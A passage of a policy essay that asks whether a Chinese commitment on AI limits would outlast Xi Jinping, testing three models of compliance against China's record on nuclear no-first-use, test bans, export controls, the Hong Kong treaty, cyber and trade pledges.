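That is a good objection to Nathan's claim about succession, but a much weaker one to Lieberthal and Oksenberg's account. A leader can be too strong for any official to oppose openly and still be unable to watch thousands of companies and local governments. The doctored air monitors in Xi'an were one result. Another, according to Colville, was that officials ignored basic safety protocols during the zero-Covid campaign.

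His more recent example is Hello, a bike-sharing company that entered the self-driving car business in June 2025 and planned to have 70,000 vehicles across China by 2027. A co-founder said safety was a priority, and China had standards for such cars, but within months one of the company's test vehicles ran over two pedestrians in Hunan province. The accident shows why a national standard and a company's assurance may not be enough, though one accident doesn't prove that officials neglected their duties.

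Beijing's demands can make enforcement harder. According to Colville, the State Council wants AI to reach 70% of China's society and economy within two years. If local officials can win promotion by spreading AI quickly, they have a reason not to look closely at companies that break safety rules.

In an institutional model, Xi's signature carries less weight unless it comes with orders, budgets and inspectors. The first breach would probably come where incentives to break the commitment are strong and supervision is weak. A succession might matter less than a reorganisation that abolished the responsible office or moved its experienced staff.

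### Would breaking a promise cost a Chinese leader anything at home?

All three models allow for audience costs. Most research on these costs is about leaders who threaten another country and then back down. A leader who expects punishment at home for backing down has a reason not to bluff, so foreigners should take his threats more seriously.

Jessica Weeks's *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) argued that autocracies can produce this effect too. In her account, an autocrat risks punishment for backing down if other members of the elite disapprove of it and are able to coordinate against him. Foreign governments must be able to see that risk, or they won't know that his threat is serious.

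Weeks tested this on military disputes from 1946 to 1999. She looked at whether the target country responded with military action, since a country that believes a threat should be less likely to resist it. Democracies had no significant advantage over most kinds of autocracy, including single-party states. Leaders of personal dictatorships did worse, which her theory predicts because their elites find it hard to act against them.

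Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser, in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), criticised the data commonly used for such tests. Many of the recorded disputes involved no explicit threat, and the target's military response was a poor measure of whether a threat had worked. Their criticism also applies to studies that found a democratic advantage, so it weakens the evidence on both sides of the debate.

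Even if Weeks is right about single-party states, it is unclear whether Xi's China still behaves like one. If the Politburo could remove him, he might lose support there by breaking a promise. But if he can remove its members more easily than they can remove him, his position is closer to a personal dictator's. A successor from the same party might start out weaker and so face higher audience costs than Xi until he built up his own following.

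Jessica Chen Weiss looked at political risks that come from outside the elite. Her *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013) compares two crises with the United States. In May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Beijing allowed angry protests. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan, it kept protesters off the streets.

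Weiss argues that street protests can make an authoritarian government's position more credible. Protests might spread or turn against the government, and they become harder to stop as they grow. Leaders who allow them accept a risk that makes it harder to back down, while preventing them signals that leaders want room to compromise. Foreign officials can see whether the government allows protests without knowing what the Politburo discussed.

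Weeks and Weiss disagree less than they may seem to, because Weeks focuses on elites who might remove an autocrat and Weiss on crowds that might threaten the whole government. Weiss's two crises both occurred under Jiang Zemin, so they show how a one-party government can use public anger, but not whether the public would hold a new leader to his predecessor's promise.

Survey experiments can measure ordinary people's reactions. Researchers randomly give people different versions of an imaginary crisis, then compare how much each group approves of the government. In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked people in China about a hypothetical confrontation with Japan over disputed territory and varied the government's reasons for not using force.

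Their results suggest that Chinese leaders have more room to back down than talk of nationalism implies. Leaders could reduce public disapproval by appealing to China's peaceful identity, pointing to the economic cost of conflict or accepting UN mediation. Backing down in response to an American threat was harder to justify. A public ultimatum from Washington over a suspected AI breach might therefore make it harder for Beijing to correct the problem.

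Xiaojun Li and Dingding Chen's *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Costs in an Authoritarian Regime* (2021) also used survey evidence from China. Respondents disapproved when the government made a threat and failed to carry it out, largely because they worried about the country's international reputation. That would give leaders some reason to keep their word even without competitive elections.

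People in China may hesitate to criticise their government in a survey. Random assignment helps because this caution affects every group, but it doesn't solve the problem if people become more cautious when the imaginary government looks weak. Survey approval also doesn't measure a leader's power, since he can lose some approval without any risk to his job.

Neither experiment included a successor who broke an earlier leader's promise. People might blame the new leader for damaging China's reputation, or accept his explanation that circumstances had changed. An experiment could test this by varying whether the leader in the story had made the promise himself.

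The larger difficulty is that nationalists may not hold a leader to a promise to limit AI as they would to a threat. In a territorial crisis, nationalists usually want their leader to stand firm, so a leader who carries out a threat also looks strong. If China secretly built a forbidden AI system, many nationalists might be pleased to learn that it had outwitted the United States. They might be angrier at a leader who had let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

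A Chinese audience also has to know about a promise before it can punish a leader for breaking it. If Xi did make the unpublished promise on military decisions that Bessent described, he could abandon it without most of the public noticing. Audience costs might help a little to hold a leader to a prominent agreement that state media had celebrated as a Chinese achievement, but they would be a poor substitute for verification.

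### Where the predictions differ

The models can overlap. Xi might approve an agreement because it serves lasting Chinese interests, but then rely on ministries that enforce it badly. The models become easier to tell apart when something goes wrong.

Suppose American intelligence finds a Chinese company training an AI system above an agreed limit, and Washington tells Beijing. If one province had protected the company, central officials might be surprised and shut the project down within days, which would fit the institutional model. If officials did nothing until Xi spoke, then all acted at once, the leader-focused model would look stronger. If China had recently gained a large technical advantage and began exceeding the limit in many places, the state-level model would explain the breaches well, especially if they continued under a new leader.

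A single case could still mislead. For example, Xi might pretend to be surprised and sacrifice one company to protect a larger secret project. The table lists evidence that would count against each model, though none of it would be decisive alone.

| Question | Leader-focused model | State-level model | Institutional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must sign? | Xi, or a successor with similar authority | Anyone authorised to act for China; the terms matter more than the signature | Xi, with clear acceptance by the bodies that control civilian and military computing |
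| What does a succession change? | Possibly a great deal, because the new leader decides afresh | Little, unless China's power or the technology has also changed | Little if the same officials and supporters remain; much more after a purge or reorganisation |
| Where do breaches start? | With an order from the top leader, or his loss of interest | With a national decision after the gains from cheating rise | In a company, province, ministry or military unit with weak supervision |
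| What would count against it? | A new leader with clearly different views keeps the same policy even when he could change it | Policy reverses sharply while China's power, technology and benefits from the deal stay much the same | Agencies with conflicting interests all carry out a reversal quickly and fully on one order from the top |

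## Which Chinese commitments have outlasted the leaders who made them?

Four older Chinese promises have each outlasted at least two changes of top leader. China pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, stopped testing them, limited its missile and nuclear exports, and signed a treaty with Britain on the future of Hong Kong. No new leader openly renounced any of them on taking over. But Britain says China is breaking the Hong Kong treaty, and the United States accuses it of secretly testing a nuclear weapon, so an AI agreement that outlasts Xi Jinping might still not be kept.

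China's top leaders have been, in order, Mao Zedong, Hua Guofeng, Deng Xiaoping, Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Xi. Deng ran the country from about 1978, although he never became Party chairman or head of state.

### No first use of nuclear weapons

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The same day, the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) declared that China would never be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". It offered only an assurance that "the Chinese people can be trusted", with no inspections.

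Mao's successors kept the pledge almost word for word. Under Jiang, China repeated it to the United Nations in its *Statement on security assurances issued on 5 April 1995*. Under Hu, Chinese officers stressed it to US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld when he visited in October 2005, according to NTI, an American group that works on nuclear dangers.

In April 2013, five months after Xi became General Secretary, a new defence white paper left out the no-first-use pledge, and some foreign analysts wondered whether he was dropping it. Officials reaffirmed it later that month. *China's Nuclear Threshold and No First-Use* (Kulacki, 2014) mentions this as one of many reaffirmations over five decades. The latest formal restatement came on 16 October 2026, the 62nd anniversary of China's first nuclear test. Li Chijiang, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN committee that the policy had not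 changed and would not change, Xinhua reported.

For decades China gave up very little by keeping this promise, because a country with a small arsenal that fired first at the United States or the Soviet Union would have invited its own destruction. The pledge also let Beijing claim to be the most restrained nuclear power. In 1994 it sent the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty committing all five to the same promise, but only Russia made a matching declaration, according to the State Council Information Office's government white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025).

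China may now be giving up more by keeping this commitment, because it has more nuclear weapons to use. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated its arsenal at 620 warheads in January 2026, more than double the number when Xi took power. *China își extinde arsenalul nuclear în cel puțin șapte situri secrete*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul about an investigation by The Telegraph, includes a forecast of 1,500 warheads by 2035. US intelligence believes China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases, according to *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026).

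None of this breaks the 1964 pledge, which set no limit on numbers. A country that intends to fire second needs weapons that can survive an attack, and extra silos help with that. But a larger force would also give a Chinese leader more options in a war over Taiwan. Some people in China have questioned the pledge itself. The South China Morning Post reported that Sha Zukang, a former disarmament ambassador, suggested in 2021 that Beijing adjust it in response to American pressure.

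Alert status is a more serious worry than warhead numbers. China has traditionally kept most warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, which makes a sudden first strike difficult. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation* noted that a 2008 white paper, published under Hu, already described steps for raising nuclear readiness in a crisis. The 2025 white paper lists early warning and "rapid response" among the abilities China is improving.

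Those abilities would allow China to launch on warning, which means firing after its sensors report incoming missiles but before any land. This is compatible with the pledge if the warning is correct, but if it is a false alarm, China will have used nuclear weapons first while its leaders believed they were keeping their word.

Outsiders can look for some of the preparations by photographing silos from satellites, and intelligence agencies may learn whether warheads have moved, but nobody can verify intentions this way. The white paper argues that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most at present, a position that suits a government that won't say how many warheads it has. In a typical exchange, reported in China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026), journalists asked the defence ministry in June about the growth of the arsenal, and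 its spokesman answered by repeating the no-first-use policy.

China has been far less willing to promise anything about the size of its arsenal. Li told the UN committee that three-way talks on cuts with the United States and Russia would be unfair and unworkable because both have much larger arsenals. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts each arsenal above 5,000 warheads. The three leaders agreed at Shenzhen in November to a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and Vladimir Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

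A cap on AI training compute would be more like a limit on warheads than a pledge about their use. China's 62 years of no first use are therefore weak evidence that it would keep, or even accept, such a cap.

### The halt to nuclear testing

In its 1964 statement Beijing also called the 1963 partial test ban between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union "a big fraud". But on 29 July 1996, after its 45th and last declared test, China announced a moratorium on nuclear testing. That September it was among the first countries to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size.

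The treaty has never come into force because 44 named countries must first ratify it, and two of them, China and the United States, have not. China's moratorium is therefore a political commitment. By signing the treaty, China also took on a limited legal duty not to defeat its purpose while ratification is pending.

Jiang made both promises, and Hu and Xi inherited them. In July 2026 foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China had kept the moratorium for all 30 years, Xinhua reported. China has also built monitoring stations for the treaty. According to the white paper, six have been certified since 2016.

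China gave up more by promising to stop nuclear testing than by promising no first use. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests by the time it stopped in 1992, so a general halt left China with much less data than the Americans had for designing new warheads. China reduced this disadvantage by finishing a series of tests before it made the promise, and it benefited as long as the Americans didn't test either.

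On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had broken the moratorium. He said it had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. He also accused the Chinese military of "decoupling", setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches distant sensors.

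The public evidence is thin. Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, the treaty's monitoring organisation, said its network had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, but these events were too weak to establish their cause from its data alone. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, pointed out that their estimated positions were well over 100 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site.

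Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors for nuclear tests, told NPR (2026) that the seismic wave pattern was consistent with an explosion. But only one station had recorded the weak signal, and he thought a natural event was still possible. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that several geological databases show no sign of a seismic event at the site itself.

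China's ambassador in Geneva did not answer the charge directly at first. On 11 February Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, rejected the charge and cited Floyd's statement that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). That statement does not rule out a test, because the network could miss a muffled one of 200 tonnes. Zhou (2026) reported in *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* that the foreign ministry also accused Washington of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. Beijing had some grounds for suspicion, since Trump had ordered the Pentagon in October 2025 to start testing on an equal basis with other countries.

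Better detection might settle such disputes in future. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes an American experiment to learn how sensors register a muffled explosion. Kommersant's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report, reports that American officials have held confidential talks with China and proposed radiation and seismic sensors. The treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspicious site, but only once it is in force. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it, so the inspections that could have confirmed or disproved the American charge remain unavailable.

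The moratorium has therefore remained declared policy through two changes of leader, but nobody outside China can be sure that the country has complied with it. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it banned training runs that were too small or too well hidden for the other side to detect.

### Missile and nuclear exports

In the 1980s and early 1990s China sold missiles and nuclear technology to countries including Pakistan and Iran. It then gave the United States a series of promises, mostly under Jiang:

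- In November 1991 it agreed to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of governments that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. It wanted American sanctions lifted in return.
- In October 1994, after new sanctions over missile parts for Pakistan, it promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles above those limits.
- In May 1996, after a Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for enriching uranium, it promised not to help nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors.
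- In October 1997 it promised not to begin new nuclear cooperation with Iran. Washington then let a long-delayed agreement on civilian nuclear trade take effect.
- In November 2000 it promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and to publish a list of controlled exports.

China had to promise restraint on missiles three times in nine years because Washington kept finding that the previous promise had not stopped the trade or did not cover what Chinese companies were selling.

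China then backed these promises with rules and officials. It issued its missile export regulations in August 2002, three months before Hu took over from Jiang. Under Hu, it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear export controls, and applied unsuccessfully to join the missile regime. Under Xi, an Export Control Law took effect in 2020, and new regulations on civilian goods with military uses followed in December 2024, according to the white paper.

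In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), Evan Medeiros, a China scholar who later advised Barack Obama, attributes much of this change to American pressure and incentives, especially in the early years. Over time China also developed its own arms control specialists, and its leaders came to care more about its reputation and the spread of nuclear weapons. Enforcement lagged because the new offices had few staff and companies could still profit from breaking the rules.

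To keep these promises, China had to give up sales and disappoint its friends, above all Pakistan, which it values as a counterweight to India. Beijing limited both by interpreting its obligations narrowly. After joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it built two more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an earlier deal covered them, though several members doubted this.

Suspected breaches have continued. In 2014 American prosecutors charged Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman they accused of supplying Iran's missile programme, and China did not hand him over. CNN reported in 2021 that US intelligence believed Saudi Arabia was making ballistic missiles with Chinese help. In September 2024 the United States sanctioned a research institute in Beijing for helping Pakistan's missile programme. China usually rejects such accusations and objects to the sanctions.

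Exports are easier to check than nuclear intentions, because goods cross borders and payments pass through banks. But a foreign government that traces a shipment to a Chinese company often can't tell whether officials approved it, ignored it or didn't know about it.

### The treaty on Hong Kong

Chinese premier Zhao Ziyang and British prime minister Margaret Thatcher signed the Sino-British Joint Declaration in December 1984. Despite its name, it is a treaty, which both governments ratified and registered with the United Nations. Britain agreed to return Hong Kong in 1997. China declared that the city would have a high degree of autonomy except in foreign affairs and defence, with its own courts, its own economic system and a list of protected freedoms. It also declared that these policies would not change for 50 years.

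The treaty survived Zhao's disgrace and Deng's retirement. In June 1989 the Party removed Zhao from office for his sympathy with the Tiananmen protesters, and he spent the rest of his life under house arrest. Deng, who had set the policy, gave up his last Party post the same year. Jiang's government still took over Hong Kong on schedule in 1997 and left most of its system in place.

Hu faced a harder choice in 2003, when Hong Kong's government withdrew a proposed security law after about half a million people marched against it. Beijing could have imposed its own law but did not.

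On 30 June 2017, five years into Xi's rule, foreign ministry spokesman Lu Kang called the Joint Declaration a historical document that "no longer has any realistic significance", as the state broadcaster CGTN worded it in *Sino-British Joint Declaration on HK 'no longer has realistic significance'*. He added that it did not bind the central government's management of Hong Kong. Ku (2017), in *Grammar Matters*, questioned whether Lu had declared the entire treaty void, as many headlines claimed. China Digital Times' *Beijing* (2017) reported, under a headline describing the treaty as still binding, that another ministry official soon clarified the remark.

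Three years after Lu spoke, the NPC Standing Committee bypassed Hong Kong's legislature and passed a national security law for the city. The law created crimes such as subversion and collusion with foreign forces, punishable by up to life in prison, and allowed mainland courts to try some cases. It also set up a central government security office in the city, over which local courts have no jurisdiction. In February 2026 a Hong Kong court sentenced Jimmy Lai, a newspaper publisher and British citizen, to 20 years in prison, according to EFE's *Pekín acusa a Londres de injerencia por críticas en informe* (2026).

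Britain says Hong Kong's security law and later changes to the city's elections broke the Sino-British Joint Declaration. In a parliamentary answer in November 2026, a minister repeated that China was in "an ongoing state of non-compliance" (UK Parliament, *Sino-British Joint Declaration*, 2026).

China replies that the treaty's core was the return of Hong Kong and that it gave Britain no right to supervise the city afterwards. Hong Kong's government repeated this position in October (HKSAR Government, 2026). *A correct understanding of Joint Declaration and British Memorandum* (2021), from Hong Kong's Department of Justice, quotes a Chinese diplomat as saying that all legal relations between Britain and Hong Kong under the treaty had ended by 1 January 2000, when a joint liaison group closed. China also treats the 50-year policies as its own declaration, which it carries out through Hong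 Kong's Basic Law.

Britain has the better legal argument. In the treaty's seventh paragraph, both governments "agree to implement the preceding declarations", which include China's policies for Hong Kong. A country can object to a broken treaty promise without claiming power over the territory concerned. Zhu also argues, in *China should honor its treaty obligations to Hong Kong*, that the treaty still binds China. But the treaty has no arbitration clause, and China does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so Britain cannot make China defend its view in court.

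Outsiders could easily check this promise, because trials and elections are public and Britain has reported to its parliament every six months since 1997. In the repeated game, detection was almost certain. China broke the promise anyway because Britain and its allies could impose only modest penalties, which suggests that verification alone may not protect an AI agreement.

### How well do the models fit?

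| Commitment | Leader-focused model | State-level model | Institutional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first use | Poor: leaders as different as Mao and Hu kept it | Good: firing first would have been disastrous under any of them | Hard to judge: nuclear command is secret and highly centralised |
| Test moratorium | Mixed: the policy survived two handovers, but any breach in 2020 happened under Xi | Good: a halt suited China while the United States also refrained | Weak: 30 years of official support have not produced ratification |
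| Export pledges | Poor: Jiang's promises grew into laws under Hu and Xi | Fair: American concessions made restraint worthwhile | Good: controls grew with the offices that ran them, and companies are behind many suspected breaches |
| Joint Declaration | Mixed: political freedoms shrank sharply under Xi, but not when he took over | Good: autonomy looked more dangerous to Beijing after the 2019 protests | Poor: Hong Kong's courts and legislature could not stop a law made in Beijing |

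The state-level model fits best, partly because it is applied in hindsight, but it doesn't explain the timing well. The Hong Kong law and the alleged nuclear test both date from June 2020, and China was starting work on its new missile silos at about the same time. Xi had already removed his term limit by then, as the leader-focused model would emphasize. But China was also much stronger than in 2012 and on far worse terms with Washington, which supports the state-level model. We can't separate the two explanations because all three cases come from the same period under the same leader.

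Whatever the cause, the trouble came roughly eight years after a change of leader, so a government that watched only for such changes would have missed it.

### Did the promises bind China, or did they stay cheap?

In a 2017 article on China's record with historical agreements, Neville-Hadley argued that Beijing honours them when it is convenient. China's no-first-use pledge on nuclear weapons is little evidence against this, because no Chinese leader seems to have wanted to break it, and none has had to keep it while losing a major war. Its survival therefore doesn't show whether a leader who wanted to break it would still keep it.

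Hong Kong offers a better test, because one treaty contained both promises that were easy for China to keep and promises that were hard. According to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, a British report from March 2026 found that the city still had a high degree of autonomy in economic and monetary affairs, and that record share listings in 2025 had strengthened it as a financial centre. The same report found that Beijing had tightened its control of the legislature and that rights continued to erode. Although the treaty protects the economic system and the freedoms with equal legal force, China kept the part that made money and abandoned much of the part that threatened its control.

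Beijing also had less to lose by 2020 if foreign investors were scared away from Hong Kong, because the city's economy was worth less than 3% of mainland China's, down from about 18% in 1997.

Some evidence suggests that the promises themselves also influenced China's behaviour. China accepted a halt to testing even though the halt favoured the United States, and for at least two decades nobody produced good evidence that it had cheated. It also gave up some profitable missile sales. The foreign ministry's clarification in 2017 suggests that someone in Beijing thought openly repudiating a treaty would harm China, even when the other party was Britain.

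In all four cases China has denied breaking its word rather than claimed a right to break it. It prefers to reinterpret an obligation, as it did with the reactors in Pakistan and the treaty on Hong Kong, though the United States alleges that it hid a breach of the test moratorium. Under a later leader, the main danger to an AI agreement may therefore be reinterpretation rather than formal withdrawal. A successor could continue to endorse the agreement while his officials argued that it didn't cover a new data centre. Defining terms such as "training run" precisely in the text would make that harder.

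### How much can four cases show?

Four commitments are a small sample, and they went through many of the same handovers. The no-first-use pledge has survived five changes of leader, the Joint Declaration three, and the other two commitments two each. Those 12 survivals come from only five handovers, and all four commitments went through the last two, in 2002 and 2012. If something unusual made those two handovers smooth, all four commitments would look durable because of it.

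These cases are also here because they are famous, some for lasting a long time and others because foreigners accused China of breaking them. They therefore can't show how often Chinese promises survive. The sample excludes promises that failed under the leader who made them.

One easily overlooked success is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China joined under Jiang. According to the white paper, China had received 701 on-site inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. This is the Chinese government's own count, but it would be hard to invent because an international body carries out the inspections. An AI agreement with inspectors might have more in common with this convention than with China's no-first-use pledge.

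The Communist Party ruled China throughout, and each new leader inherited the same party and army, and most of the same officials. The pledge not to use nuclear weapons first did survive the Party's sometimes violent internal struggles, including the arrest of Mao's widow and her allies in 1976 and Deng's removal of Hua Guofeng. But none of the four cases shows what would happen to a promise if the Party split or lost power.

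## Which Chinese commitments held or failed under a single leader?

The Hong Kong treaty showed that a promise can fail without a change of leader. Promises that China made or broke under Xi Jinping help to explain why, because he led the country throughout. The comparison is imperfect because Xi dealt with three American presidents and may have changed his mind.

A promise can fail for at least four reasons:

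- The leadership decides to break it.
- The leadership wants to keep it, but companies, local governments or state agencies don't obey.
- The wording is so loose that the two sides never agreed on what China had promised.
- China withdraws its cooperation to punish the other side in an unrelated dispute.

The best clue to whether the leadership ordered a breach is usually what it does once someone exposes it.

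### The pledge against commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage. The White House published the wording in a fact sheet. The pledge left the two governments free to spy on each other for security reasons. They also agreed to hold talks on cybercrime twice a year and to set up a hotline.

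The best public measurements come from FireEye, an American company that investigates computer break-ins. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. It identified 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them in the United States. The monthly count fell from above 70 in April 2014 to below five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought at the time that China was keeping its word.

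But the fall in hacking began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributed it to several pressures. Xi was reorganising the military and punishing officers who used state resources for private ends. Security companies had publicly exposed Chinese hacking units. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking, and in the weeks before Xi's visit American officials signalled that they were preparing sanctions. Hacking fell further just before he arrived, possibly to avoid embarrassing him, FireEye thought.

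The pledge may therefore have recorded a change Xi had already begun. It could still have helped prolong the decline, since the count stayed low for at least eight months afterwards, but nobody can say what would have happened without it.

Two weeks after the announcement, Mattis (2015) proposed a stricter test in *Lingering Questions over the U.S.–China Cyber Affirmation*. If Xi meant what he had said, hacking should drop dramatically within weeks, with the military cutting back first. Early on, America's counterintelligence chief saw "no indication" of a change, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*. FireEye's later figures make this less damning, because they show that hacking had already fallen a long way, so a sudden further drop would have been hard to see.

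FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, mostly among its own customers. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* raised the possibility that Chinese hackers had become harder to catch. They may also have shifted to targets in other countries. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* (2016) cites a report by the Russian company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in early 2016.

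In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking companies that manage other firms' computer systems to reach their clients in at least a dozen countries. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said the activity violated the 2015 pledge. Britain made the same complaint about a similar promise it had received in 2015, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018). No court has tested these allegations, and Beijing rejected them. The alleged hacking ran from about 2006 to 2018, so some of it came before the pledge.

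#### Did Xi lose control of the hackers?

Obama said at the 2015 news conference that Xi had told him he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). FireEye's findings give this some support, because the 72 groups included contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals as well as soldiers and officials, and FireEye doubted that the government directed them all equally closely. EastWest Institute's *The China-U.S. Cyber Spying Deal* mentions analysts who blamed much of the hacking on rogue members of the military and intelligence services.

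The 2018 case is harder to explain this way. The two men worked for a company in Tianjin. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With the Ministry of State Security Charged* that they acted in association with the local bureau of China's foreign intelligence service. Hacking work had been moving towards that service since about the time of the pledge. The security company CrowdStrike found that Xi was giving civilian security ministries more power over digital operations at the military's expense, the Christian Science Monitor reported. If the allegations are true, an agency that Xi had just strengthened was breaking his promise through a contractor it could blame.

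The pledge's wording gave Beijing another loophole, because it covered theft only if the thief intended to help companies compete. FireEye often saw hackers take material, such as navigation technology, that both an army and a manufacturer could use. Mattis argued that China did not separate commercial interests from national security as Americans did, and pointed out that American spies would have to get inside Chinese corporate networks to check where stolen data ended up.

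China may also have been retaliating over the trade war. By late 2018 Washington had put tariffs on about half of what it bought from China, so Beijing had less to lose by annoying it. But Segal (2018), in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property*, saw evidence that Beijing had adapted its methods after the downturn in theft. That suggests the leadership still wanted the secrets and chose to take them more quietly.

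### Xi's words about the Spratly Islands

At the same news conference, Xi spoke about the Spratlys, a group of reefs and islets in the South China Sea that several countries claim. China had been turning seven reefs there into large artificial islands since 2013. Xi said the construction did not target any country and that China "does not intend to pursue militarization".

The Diplomat (2018) notes that many analysts later described this statement as a pledge. It was a weak pledge, because "does not intend" describes only a current plan, which can change. The White House fact sheet that contained the cyber pledge did not mention the islands. The statement had no agreed text, and neither did the promise on military AI that Bessent described in November 2026.

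China soon narrowed Xi's statement about not militarizing the islands. In October 2015 the foreign ministry confirmed that they would have "necessary military facilities", as The Diplomat's *China Won’t ‘Militarize’ the South China Sea* (2015) reported. It was also disputed whether the statement covered the Paracel Islands, further north, where China put anti-aircraft missiles on one island in early 2016. The Diplomat's *Xi Jinping and Maritime Militarization* (2016) argued that Xi had meant only the Spratlys, and noted that the interpreter seemed to have stumbled.

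That defence became much weaker in December 2016, when satellite images showed what appeared to be anti-aircraft guns and missile defences on all seven Spratly reefs. Analysts still disagreed about whether such weapons breached Xi's statement. The Diplomat (2016) published an argument that they did not, while The Diplomat's *It's Official* (2016) described them as an obvious breach. China's defence ministry said it was legitimate to deploy "necessary defense facilities".

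This argument can justify a few guns to protect a lighthouse, but it is much harder to apply to what followed. In May 2019 the top American general, Joseph Dunford, listed 3,000-metre runways, ammunition stores and regular deployments of missile defences, and said Xi had gone back on his word, according to Inquirer's *Xi broke promise on South China Sea, says top US general* (2019). In 2020 the US State Department also cited anti-ship cruise missiles, The Washington Times (2020) reported.

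China's main justification is that the United States militarised the area first by sending warships past the reefs. But work on the bases had begun two years before Xi spoke, so they can hardly have been a response to patrols after his speech. It is also implausible that Xi lacked control, since the armed forces, not companies, install cruise missiles, and they answer to him. Xi made this decision, and the vague wording made it easier to deny.

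The statement may even have helped him. The Diplomat's 2018 article argues that it was partly why China could spend years building its bases with little interference. The penalty was small and came late, when in May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a naval exercise off Hawaii.

### The purchases in the Phase One trade deal

On 15 January 2020 Donald Trump and Vice Premier Liu He signed the Phase One agreement, which paused the trade war. Unlike the Spratly statement, it contained exact numbers. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at the 2017 rate. The agreement set separate targets for farm products, manufactured goods, energy and services.

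Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American research centre, tracked the results in *China bought none of the extra $200 billion of US exports in Trump's trade deal* (2022). China bought about 58% of the full two-year target of $502 billion, slightly less than the roughly $302 billion it would have bought by staying at its 2017 level. It came closest to the target on farm products, at 83%, and did worst on energy, at 37%.

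China had a good excuse for part of the shortfall. The first COVID-19 lockdown began in Wuhan eight days after the signing. Chinese tourists and students stayed at home, so purchases of services fell far short of the target. Oil prices collapsed, so each barrel counted for less towards a target set in dollars. Boeing aircraft were supposed to make up a large part of the manufactured goods, but the company's best-selling model was grounded after two crashes.

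The United States also hurt the deal by keeping most of its tariffs in place and tightening its limits on sales to Chinese technology companies. Many economists had thought the targets unrealistic even before the pandemic.

The pandemic is a weaker excuse for 2021, when China's total imports rose by about 30% in dollar terms to a record, but its purchases from America still fell far short of the targets. Beijing could have ordered state companies to buy more, as it seems to have done with farm products. It apparently decided that the deal wasn't worth the cost of buying things it didn't need. But some of the shortfall fits none of the four causes, because China had promised something its government did not fully control.

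China did better on other parts of the deal. It opened more of its financial sector to foreign firms and removed some barriers to American food. Officials could do both by changing rules, without finding buyers.

Phase One had precise terms, but it had no court or arbitrator. If talks over a complaint failed, the complaining side could impose a penalty, and the other side could accept it or leave the agreement. Public customs data showed that China had missed its purchase targets, but Joe Biden's administration kept the existing tariffs and imposed no new penalty. Trump's trade officials opened an investigation in October 2025, nearly four years after the deadline.

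### A banned gas over eastern China

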